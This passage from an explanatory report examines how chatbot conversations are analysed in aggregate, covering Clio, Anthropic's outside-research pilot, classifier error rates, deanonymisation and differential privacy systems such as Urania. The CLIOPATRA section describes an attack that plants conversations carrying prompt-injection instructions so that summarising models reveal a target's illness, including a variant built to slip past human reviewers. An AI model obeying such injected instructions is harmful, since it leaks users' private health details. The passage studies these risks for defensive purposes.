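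Fixed categories are also useful for testing a specific belief. An earlier analysis of online posts suggested that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

However, the study excluded users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions. But people worry about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots, and the known misuse is in the banned accounts. The study is therefore a reliable guide to ordinary adult use but provides very little evidence about harm.

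Chatterji and colleagues also wanted to know users' jobs, which ChatGPT does not record. They used a data clean room, a computing environment where two parties can run agreed calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A vendor supplied the occupations and education of about 130,000 users, compiled from public sources. Six coauthors, and then the outside partner, had to approve each query. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If there had been 99 anaesthesiologists, the output would have merged them into a broader group, such as medical professionals, or suppressed them.

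The clean room stopped the researchers from looking up anyone's job, and the vendor deleted its data afterwards. But a person who never told ChatGPT their occupation could still have it matched to their account.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used fixed categories to follow the same people over time. They studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each conversation with one of nine purposes and one of thirty subjects. They found that individuals changed their habits very little, and that overall use changed mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Random samples of conversations would have shown that overall use changed, but not why.

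To find the reason, the researchers had to keep each person's conversations together under an anonymous identifier for up to six months. They removed details such as email addresses and reported figures only for groups of more than 200 users. But months of one person's requests can reveal much more than a single request can, so the dataset is more sensitive than OpenAI's sample of single messages.

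Hicke and Tomlinson also had the model judge whether each conversation had completed the user's task, and this turned out to be surprisingly difficult. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them. Some of that agreement was luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

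A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% of the conversations by chance. The model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%.

The test sample contained an unusually high share of the rarer labels. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that on a normal mix, one person would have agreed with the model on 72% of conversations and the other on 81%. They also found that many public conversations the model had labelled incomplete had no task to complete. In some, the user had only typed "Hi". They therefore treat the label as a rough measure of how concrete a task was. A better model might not have helped much, because people did not agree on the right answer.

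### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the three outside research groups could choose what to ask. By contract, Anthropic could review their work for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information and accuracy, but the groups could otherwise publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the procedure. Each group proposed a set of questions and tested them on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams checked the final questions. Its staff then ran them on Claude conversations and inspected every cluster summary before giving the groups the results, which they had about 60 days to analyse.

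The data came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. It excluded the Team and Enterprise plans and the API, so a deployer such as a medical-records company would not appear in it. For METR, Anthropic sampled only people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models.

| Group | Conversations with | Subject | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
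| Stanford | Claude.ai | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33%, plus one question removed entirely | 3.85%, without that question |
| METR | Claude Code, the coding agent | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says that it redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, but shared most of what it found about other misuse. The Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes the removal more broadly, saying that Anthropic took out the fewer than 5% of conversations that "did not comply with their usage policies". The difference matters to anyone using the data to estimate how common misuse is.

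Anthropic reported a Stanford finding that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The paper's figure is 56%, but it covers only conversations that contained a task to assess. About 34% contained none, so the share of all conversations is closer to 37%, which is still a lot. About 24% of conversations about law and finance were in the highest category, where a mistake could have severe consequences.

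Shao and colleagues also found that the user led the work in 72% of conversations, and that about half contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks and 13% of those about the most serious ones. This is mildly reassuring for a developer worried about people trusting its model too much, though the researchers could not see what users did with the output after the chat.

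In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are only correlations, and the method may have produced part of them, because the same model judged both the user's mood and Claude's behaviour from the same text. If Claude tends to describe both sides of a pleasant conversation as pleasant, that would account for some of the correlation.

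In METR's preliminary results, newer models save more time than older ones. Anthropic drew the sample from both sides of a model release so that METR could compare use before and after. The project overlaps with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, so METR and Anthropic will eventually have separate answers to similar questions. Comparing the answers will be a useful check on both studies, although both rely on Claude's judgement of conversations that neither team reads.

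The pilot was only partly independent. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs on its own data, and made the final decision on what to share. It has published the exact outputs the groups received, so other researchers can redo the analysis, but not the step that turned conversations into clusters, where the most worrying errors occur.

### Mistakes that nobody can look up

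A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will answer even when the conversation contains no evidence. In an example from Anthropic's guidance to the three groups, Claude is asked about the user's attitude to running, and might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it because reading is a stationary activity. Asking "What did the assistant do wrong?" would make it look as if something goes wrong in every conversation. Researchers can avoid this by allowing the answer "nothing notable", or by first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

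The descriptions also tend to make Claude's behaviour sound worse than it was, partly because Clio's prompts slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harm. Claude's own habits add to this bias. It can describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". The bias is reasonable for a safety team looking for leads, since a false lead takes up only an hour of somebody's time. But it makes the clusters a poor basis for estimating how often Claude misbehaves, and Anthropic advises researchers not to use them for that.

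Other errors come from the grouping. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, as happened with the mould question in the small example. Clio may also split one activity between several clusters because Claude worded the answers differently, or merge several rare activities to reach the minimum size. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what those categories contain.

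These problems are worse for some questions than for others. The 2024 accuracy figures are for questions about a conversation's topic. In the original study, nobody tested Clio on questions about Claude's conduct or users' emotions, and Anthropic warns against citing the figures to support results on such questions. Much of what the Oxford and Stanford groups asked was of this kind.

Small changes to a question's wording can greatly alter the results. For each of their questions, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels agreed only 56% of the time at first, so the team rewrote the questions until agreement reached 100%. The improvement is real, but ten conversations is a very small sample. A classifier that is 75% accurate would still label all ten correctly about 6% of the time. The team also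 measured the final agreement on the same ten conversations they had used to improve each question.

They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. Their measure was normalised entropy:

H_norm = −(sum of p × log p over all categories) ÷ log K

Here p is the share of conversations in a category and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly. The questions the paper singles out scored between 0.75 and 0.80. This check led the team to change some scales from five points to six, because the model kept choosing the middle value. But the check cannot detect wrong answers, since a classifier that picked labels at random would score close to 1.

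WildChat is a poor stand-in for a developer's own traffic. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. One reason may be that people use the services differently. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even among WildChat's least active users, 21.6% of conversations were creative writing, compared with 3.5% for the equivalent Copilot users. Chatterji and colleagues also validated their categories on WildChat, so their ChatGPT figures assume that a model which labels WildChat conversations correctly will label others equally well.

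The assumption matters most for rare harms. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves some particular harm, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will report a share of about 1.1%, eleven times the truth. An analyst who knew the classifier's error rates could correct for this:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

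But the analyst has to measure the false alarm rate on conversations that somebody is allowed to read. If that rate was 1% on WildChat but is 0.8% on the developer's traffic, the corrected share comes out below zero.

Anthropic's own researchers revise bad questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. In the pilot, Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because its staff strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions. They presumably noticed because the descriptions looked odd, and believable errors would have been much harder to spot. A few authorised employees could read a small sample of real conversations, as they did for the 2024 tests, or the developer could ask some users for permission to check the labels on theirs. Either would catch many errors with little loss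 of privacy.

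## How private details can leak from aggregate summaries

A published cluster summary can expose a user's private details to anyone, and the developer may never find out. When an employee reads a few conversations to check a classifier, those users also lose some privacy, but only to one person whom the developer can identify.

Anthropic published the results of its 2026 pilot with a privacy threat model, which describes the harms the company wants to prevent and the attackers it expects. A summary can fail to protect privacy in four main ways, shown here with the tenants' letters and the mould question from the earlier example.

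| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Naming a person | The summary repeats Dana Whitlock's name |
| Linking records | Someone matches details in the summary to a public notice and works out who wrote the letter |
| Inferring a sensitive fact | A neighbour learns that the person with the mouldy flat has a lung disease |
| Exposing a small group or an organisation | The summary reveals what the managers of Alder Court use Claude for |

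Anthropic checks its releases against the three tests in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU privacy regulators. The tests require that no combination of details is unique to one person, that nobody can match the data to other records about the same person, and that the data does not support a "specific and meaningful" inference about anyone. An inference counts only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. A finding that people with lung disease often ask about mould would pass even if it made someone wonder about a neighbour.

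The EDPB wants every person in a dataset to be protected, so protecting people well on average is not enough. The chance of identifying any one person has to be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, given the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

### Copied names and matched records

The simplest leak happens when a summary copies text from a conversation. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with canaries, which are invented email addresses, phone numbers and other strings that are easy to spot if they leak. About 60% of the 3,000 artificial conversations contained canaries, and the conversations were sorted into 54 clusters. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries leaked at least one (96.2%). But each summary quoted very little, so only 51 of the 1,835 canaries appeared (2.8%).

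Mehta then set a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and added a filter that deletes any text formatted like an email address, a phone number or a postcode. No canaries leaked, and 32 of the 54 clusters remained. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the filter's list of patterns included the canaries' own format. Mehta did not test the two safeguards separately, so the minimum may have contributed little. Unlike Clio's minimum, it counted only conversations, not accounts.

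Clio's summaries describe conversations instead of quoting them, so the 96.2% figure is a reason to avoid quotation, not an estimate of how often Clio leaks. Pattern filters also miss descriptions that identify someone without a name. Mr Osei, for example, would know who "the manager who wrote to flat 4 about a new bank account" was.

Matching descriptions like this to public records used to take patience and expertise. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) showed that it has become cheap, using interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025 after redacting some details. In 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists, the interviewee discussed published work. Li used a model with web search to look for the publications and confirmed six matches by comparing the texts. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less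 than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". An interview about someone's research also contains far more searchable detail than two sentences about 50 people. But the risk from any published text grows as models improve and more material goes online. Li notes that some of the unmatched scientists may become identifiable when their papers come out.

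### What remains after the identifiers have gone

A model can guess a good deal about people even when their statements about themselves are missing. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated things like their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from what was left.

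They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (how often the model is right when it names a category) and recall (how many members of the category it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always naming the most common answer. For country and gender, the first 5% of a history was usually enough. For age, the model barely beat a much simpler statistical method, which scored 0.48.

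The country score may be too high, because most Brazilians can be identified by their Portuguese and place names may have been left in the text. The paper's introduction describes software that removed those names, but its methods section describes using that software only for a separate count of what people disclose. The model tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people with technical skill were Western, so it correctly identified the gender of only half of the women and the country of only 53% of the Pakistani users. It didn't correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An advertiser or employer who relied on such guesses could harm people whether the guesses were right or wrong.

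The results come from whole histories, so they apply best to datasets that group conversations by person, as Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Copilot did. They are weak evidence about cluster summaries, which don't link a person's conversations to each other.

Readers can also infer details from aggregate figures by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic, a cluster contains 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system has suppressed the "high" category because it is too small, but the one remaining conversation must belong there. This inference is harmless unless someone also knows who had that conversation, and Anthropic counts it as a privacy harm only if it leads to one of the other disclosures.

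A fact about a group can also expose its members. Anthropic's examples are a recognisable local congregation and a company whose product plans leak. Anthropic sets no minimum safe group size, because the safe size depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters much less if the subject is swimming than if it is ending a relationship.

Before publishing the pilot's clusters, Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London check them for all these failures. The specialists had two weeks, the threat model and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available. Anthropic reports that they identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It also thinks a company's private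 tool is unlikely to be identified this way, because the pilot excluded business customers.

### Planting conversations to expose someone else's

The Imperial team worked from finished clusters, but in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker who interferes earlier. Suppose this attacker knows a woman's age and one of her symptoms, and wants to know what illness she has discussed with a chatbot. The attacker opens fake accounts and plants 49 conversations that resemble the one she probably had. If the minimum group size is 50, these need one more conversation to form a published cluster. If the cluster appears, the attacker has reason to think hers is in it.

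The planted text also contains instructions that Clio's models treat as their own, a trick called prompt injection. The instructions make the model that writes the cluster summary mention the illness. The attacker then only has to find and read the summary.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of Clio. They had Claude write 100 medical conversations about fictional patients, each mentioning one of 47 possible illnesses, then placed each one in turn among 1,000 chats from WildChat and ran the attack. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, as well as the list of illnesses. As a baseline, Claude guessed the illness correctly 22% of the time from the same facts, without seeing any summaries. The team left out Clio's privacy check at this stage and tested it separately.

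| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets grouped with the planted conversations | Illness found, guessing when unsure | Targets answered when the attacker guesses only if sure | Precision of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

With the Claude models, the cautious attacker abstained on 83% of the targets and was right about all the others. This is more worrying than the 39%, because an attacker who knows which answers to trust has learned something. By contrast, an educated guess does not disclose personal data even if it is correct, according to *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Still, 17 answers is a small sample, and getting all of them right would not be very surprising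 even if the true precision were only about 85%.

The paper's headline figures come from different set-ups. The 39% in its abstract is for Claude and includes lucky guesses. In a simpler version of the attack, which searches the summaries for matching words, the figure was 34%. The attacker was sure about 17%, and the rest were correct guesses. The conclusion says that the attack works on up to 65% of the conversations with nearly 100% precision, but that is for Qwen, and the equivalent for Claude is 17%. The abstract's "close to 100%" is also for Qwen, with an attacker who knows five symptoms, in which case guessing alone succeeds half the time.

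The attack gets much weaker as the dataset grows, because the target's conversation is more likely to land in a different cluster. With Claude and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker extracted the illness of 26% of targets from a dataset of 1,000 chats, 8% from 10,000 and 2% (two people out of 100) from 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues regard even a handful of exposed users as a serious breach, which fits the EDPB's view that protection has to cover everyone.

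Across the four model families, the team ran Clio's privacy check on 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted an illness, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that the ages, genders and illnesses were common. This is reasonable from a stranger's perspective, because a summary about a young man with a fever and a kidney infection identifies him only to the person who wrote the other 49 conversations. No model could therefore detect the leak from the summary alone. Tamkin and colleagues found no private details in Clio's cluster summaries in 2024, but they were not looking for leaks of this kind.

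### Whether anyone would bother

Anthropic acknowledges in its threat model that someone could plant conversations, but says the difficulty of doing so is "far out of proportion to the reward". Some premises of this argument are stronger than others.

One defence is that attackers don't know a study's questions or dates in advance, because Anthropic reveals them only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues tested the most predictable question, what the user had asked for, and the attack might fail against the unusual questions that outside researchers choose. But Anthropic's Economic Index now uses conversations sampled every day, so someone who kept planting conversations would not need to know the dates, and could guess the questions from earlier editions. The defence also works only while a study's configuration is secret, yet Anthropic says elsewhere in its threat model that it does not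 treat the configuration as secret.

Random sampling is a much better defence. Suppose the chatbot service with 200 million conversations a week analyses a random 250,000 of them. The target's conversation then has a one in 800 chance of being included, and the attacker would have to plant about 39,200 conversations to get 49 into the sample. If the attack then worked on 2% of targets, as it did among 100,000 chats, the overall chance of success would be about one in 40,000.

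Planting more conversations guards against bad luck in the sampling, but it also makes the target's conversation less likely to be used in the summary. Clio writes each summary from 50 of the answers in a cluster, so with 1,000 planted conversations in the cluster, the target's has about a 5% chance of being used. A service this large may also have several women of the same age with the same symptom, so the attacker could end up with a stranger's diagnosis.

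Anthropic also relies on review by software and staff, but the software failed in the tests described above. Annamalai and colleagues made a disguised version of the attack to get past human readers. Its summaries look like ordinary requests but still name the illness. With the Claude models, only about 15% of these summaries contained an age, gender or symptom, and the cautious attacker abstained on 75% of targets, compared with 74% for the original attack. The team didn't test whether people noticed anything odd, but Anthropic's reviewers would probably miss some of these summaries.

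Whether the reward is too small depends on who wants it. Anthropic assumes an outsider who uses public information and spends some money on computing. It based this on the ICO's "motivated intruder", but the ICO also includes stalkers, estranged partners, investigators who question acquaintances, and people with permission to see the data. An estranged partner might know all five symptoms and badly want the diagnosis, but would have easier ways to get it than writing 39,200 conversations. A government looking for information about a dissident could more easily make the effort.

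Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit excluded the adversary they studied, who plants conversations in the data before it is clustered. They are right, because the auditors received only finished clusters. The audit is useful evidence that a skilled reader cannot easily identify people from what Anthropic published, but it did not test planted conversations. A better test would let an outside team plant conversations about consenting volunteers in Anthropic's real traffic without telling the reviewers.

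Until someone runs that test, Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable for its own large studies, mainly because of the sampling, but it does not apply to small ones. If the medical-records company ran a copy of Clio on all 1,000 of last month's support chats, the target's conversation would certainly be included, and anyone with an account could add 49 more. Annamalai and colleagues call runs on 1,000 or even 10,000 chats inherently unsafe.

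### Larger groups, restricted access and better filters

Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This would make it harder to trace a cluster to one building, congregation or software tool. It would also make an attacker plant more conversations. With a minimum of 500, the attack in the example above would require about 399,000 planted conversations instead of 39,200. But an attacker with enough accounts can fill a cluster of any size. A large cluster also doesn't protect its members if they all share the sensitive fact. If 10,000 people in a cluster all asked about their own bankruptcy, knowing that someone is in the cluster reveals their bankruptcy. Larger minimums would also hide more of the rare uses, including a fraud ring with ten accounts.

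Restricting access to the summaries protects against outsiders, since someone who plants conversations but never sees the summaries learns nothing. In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines criticises Anthropic for missing this attack in its original analysis, because privacy researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes are vulnerable to planted data. But he concedes that Clio may not need formal guarantees in practice if Anthropic samples the conversations and keeps the results private.

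Anthropic has published the pilot's clusters and says in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that it hopes to expand the programme. Attackers can read published clusters, and nobody can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it. Sharing results only with approved researchers would be a compromise, but it would not stop a curious employee from working with an outsider, one of the scenarios in *CLIOPATRA*.

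Filters work best before private details reach a cluster. In a second experiment, Annamalai and colleagues tried to extract invented API keys, secret codes that let software use an online service. They succeeded in 56 of 100 cases, although the targets made this easier by telling the model to reproduce the key exactly. In the other 44, the key could not be extracted because Clio's description of the individual conversation had already left it out. Developers could delete keys, names and addresses at that stage without losing anything an analyst needs.

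They can't do the same with illnesses if they want to know which illnesses people ask about. In the copy of Clio that used Claude, 49% of the descriptions of individual conversations still mentioned the disease. Filtering out the attacker's conversations would help more here, for example by looking for many similar requests from new accounts. Clio's published design does not remove duplicates. Annamalai and colleagues expect attackers to get around such a filter by varying the wording, and the disguised version of their attack already did so.

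A filter can only block attacks it detects, so a new kind of attack may get through. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its protection does not depend on what the attacker knows or what data they plant.

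## Differential privacy and sealed hardware as guarantees

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Software usually does this by adding random noise to counts before anyone sees them. With enough noise, the planted cluster in the attack on Clio would sometimes appear without the target's conversation and sometimes be absent with it, so the attacker could not be sure whether the conversation was there.

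The noise added in differential privacy protects only the results, so users must still trust the company that holds their conversations unless the analysis runs in a trusted execution environment. This is sealed hardware that runs only approved code and lets outsiders verify which code it is running. Google has combined this hardware with differential privacy.

### What the formula promises

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. An analysis M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

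Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is 1.04 when ε = 0.04, 2.7 when ε = 1, and about 22,000 when ε = 10. The allowance δ covers rare cases in which the e^ε limit fails, so developers choose a tiny value such as one in a million.

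Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain woman's conversation is in the data. Leaving δ aside, a result with ε = 1 can raise that to 73% at most, whatever else the attacker knows or has planted. With ε = 0.04 the maximum is 51%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995%.

The formula is designed to let people learn facts about groups, such as that people with lung disease often ask about mould. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, includes revealing useful information about the population in its definition of a privacy-preserving analysis. But facts about a group can affect even someone who has never used a chatbot, and a company's product plans could still leak if enough of its employees discussed them with one.

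### One conversation or one person

A record can be one conversation or everything one user has written. If it is one conversation and ε is 1, a patient who discussed an illness in 40 conversations has a combined ε of up to 40. To protect users as well as conversations, the software has to limit each user's total contribution.

Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, does this by clipping. The software adds up a user's contributions to all topics and, if the total exceeds a fixed bound B, scales them down:

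clipped contribution = contribution × B ÷ max(B, user's total)

With B = 1, the patient's 40 conversations would count as one, and the fraud ring's 400 conversations from ten accounts would count as ten.

Every further analysis of the same records weakens the guarantee. By the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so two reports with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2. Developers therefore treat ε as a budget that each query partly uses up. The values don't add up across reports on separate records. If a developer publishes a report with ε = 1 every week on that week's conversations, each conversation still has ε = 1 at the end of the year, but a user who chats every week has a combined ε of 52.

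A claim of differential privacy means little without ε, δ, the unit of privacy and the period it covers. NIST warns that a software vendor may promise that nobody can be re-identified, and that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. In March 2025 it published final guidelines by Near and colleagues to help organisations evaluate such promises.

### The fraud ring and the noisy threshold

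When software discovers topics in the data and only one person raised a topic, publishing even its name exposes that person. The software therefore adds noise to each topic's count and publishes the topic only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold.

Suppose each account can contribute once, to one topic, and the software uses Laplace noise, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The chance that this noise exceeds a positive number x is ½ × e^(−εx). A topic that one account raised has a count of 1, so it passes the threshold T only if the noise exceeds T − 1. Setting the chance of that to δ gives:

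T = 1 + ln(1 ÷ 2δ) ÷ ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14.1. If the software gave the fraud ring's ten accounts a topic of their own, the topic would appear only if the noise exceeded 4.1.

| Accounts in the group | Chance that the topic appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 13 | 16% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 30 | Over 99.9999% |

An attacker who plants 13 accounts will see the topic 16% of the time without the target and 44% of the time with her. The second figure is e times the first, the most the formula allows. Under a fixed minimum of 14 accounts, the figures would be 0% and 100%.

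A developer who guarantees that small groups of patients stay hidden also hides small groups of criminals, such as a fraud ring, because a count of ten patients with a rare disease looks the same as a count of ten criminals.

Loosening the guarantee to ε = 2 would lower the threshold to 7.6 and reveal the ring of ten 99.6% of the time. But a group of ten patients would appear just as often, and an attacker who was 50% sure about one of them could become 88% sure. Repeating the ε = 1 analysis every week would give the ring a 34% chance of appearing at least once in a year, but by then every account active each week, including the ring's, would have a combined ε of 52.

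The developer can avoid the threshold by listing the topics in advance, because a name that was already on the list reveals nothing. The software can then publish a noisy count for every topic, however small. With ε = 1, a true count of ten would be published as a number between 7 and 13 about 95% of the time. But somebody would have to think of the fraud in advance to list it, so the threshold most hinders the search for new kinds of misuse.

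These figures are for a case favorable to the developer, in which the analysis covers every conversation rather than a sample and the software distinguishes the ring's letters from the similar ones that property managers write.

### Urania, a private relative of Clio

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that groups and summarises conversations much as Clio does, but applies differential privacy at each step that could reveal information.

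Like Clio, Urania first turns a short summary of each conversation into a vector. It then uses a private version of k-means to produce noisy cluster centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a threshold.

A language model samples conversations from each remaining cluster and assigns each one up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A language model then writes a title and description for the cluster from these keywords alone. This last step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because further processing cannot make a differentially private result less private.

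The letters to tenants might produce the keywords "rent", "payments" and "correspondence", and the title "Letters about rent payments". Dana Whitlock's name would not appear, because it isn't on the list. An attacker who planted instructions in a conversation could change only which listed words the model chose for it.

The list can come from public data or from the private conversations. In the second case, a model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation, and a noisy threshold removes the rare ones. The threshold has to be higher when each conversation can contribute several keywords. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Liu and colleagues' version of the formula gives a threshold of 14 for one keyword per conversation and 66 for five. A word that only the fraud ring used would be unlikely to get onto the list unless the ring used it in dozens of conversations.

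Clio's code is not public, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of it, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics in the copy's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The ε totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Liu and colleagues' name for the setting | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
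| No privacy | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting lets one conversation change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148, and it loses over 90% of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest private settings, the number of summaries fell by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which kinds, and anyone looking for misuse would need to know that.

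A language model preferred Urania's summaries to the Clio copy's in 62% to 70% of cases. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) suggests that the restriction to common keywords made Urania's summaries more concise. But both systems' summaries scored poorly when the model rated them separately, averaging under 1.4 out of 5. In one example, where a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human judges might notice the loss of detail more than the model did.

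A private summary can also be false. If noise raises an empty cluster's count above the size threshold, Urania gives the cluster random keywords, and the model describes conversations that never took place. Razeghi's system adds a program that rejects any summary whose topics, figures or rankings don't match the private results. This catches details the model made up, but not errors in the private results.

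Liu and colleagues tested privacy directly by running Urania and the Clio copy on 100 invented conversations. In half of 200 runs, one of these was a sensitive medical conversation. An attacker tried to tell whether it was present by checking how closely any of the summaries resembled it. The attacker's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the Clio copy.

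Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection", which overstates the result. With 100 runs of each kind, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be luck. The attack was also weak, since it barely worked even against the unprotected system. The test used ε = 21, at which the formula lets a probability change by a factor of over a billion. In a harder test, Annamalai and colleagues attacked a simplified version of Urania. The precision of their confident answers was 100% against Clio, between 15% and 51% against the simplified Urania at ε = 25, and between 58% and 100% at ε = 50. Urania's proof is a better reason to trust it, provided that ε is small.

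### Smaller budgets and larger samples

Urania does worst when an analyst wants a specific figure. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, had a language model answer questions about WildChat using only what each private system had released. At ε = 1, the model answered 6% correctly from Urania's output and 63% from the output of their own system, SHIP. SHIP starts with the analyst's questions, builds a table of categories to suit them, and fills it with artificial records that preserve the overall patterns. The comparison favours SHIP, since Urania is designed for open-ended exploration.

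SHIP also partly compensates for the rare categories that its noisy threshold removes. After that step, a language model proposes plausible additions from its general knowledge, without looking at the private data. It might propose "payment fraud" this way, but it would probably miss a scheme that nobody has described before.

A larger dataset helps more, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applies Urania to 2.1 million conversations with Google's image generator and reports a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, with δ = 0. Someone with 25 of these conversations would have a combined ε of at most 1. This is a far stronger guarantee than any in the original tests.

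Random sampling probably contributed, since a conversation that is unlikely to enter the analysis is unlikely to affect it. If each conversation has a probability q of being included, the guarantee improves to:

ε after sampling = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With q = 1% and ε = 1, this gives 0.017, but the analysis then misses most of what a small group does.

The study produced about 800 clusters, such as "Product Image Editing: Focus on White Backgrounds", and found that nearly 80% of the social and viral requests involved people. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that fitted none of their categories, and kept recreational clusters only if they matched trends already known from the press and social media. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but it would probably have removed any unfamiliar kind of misuse. They also couldn't check the model's labels against real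 conversations, or see when one person came back with a related request.

### Keeping the operator out

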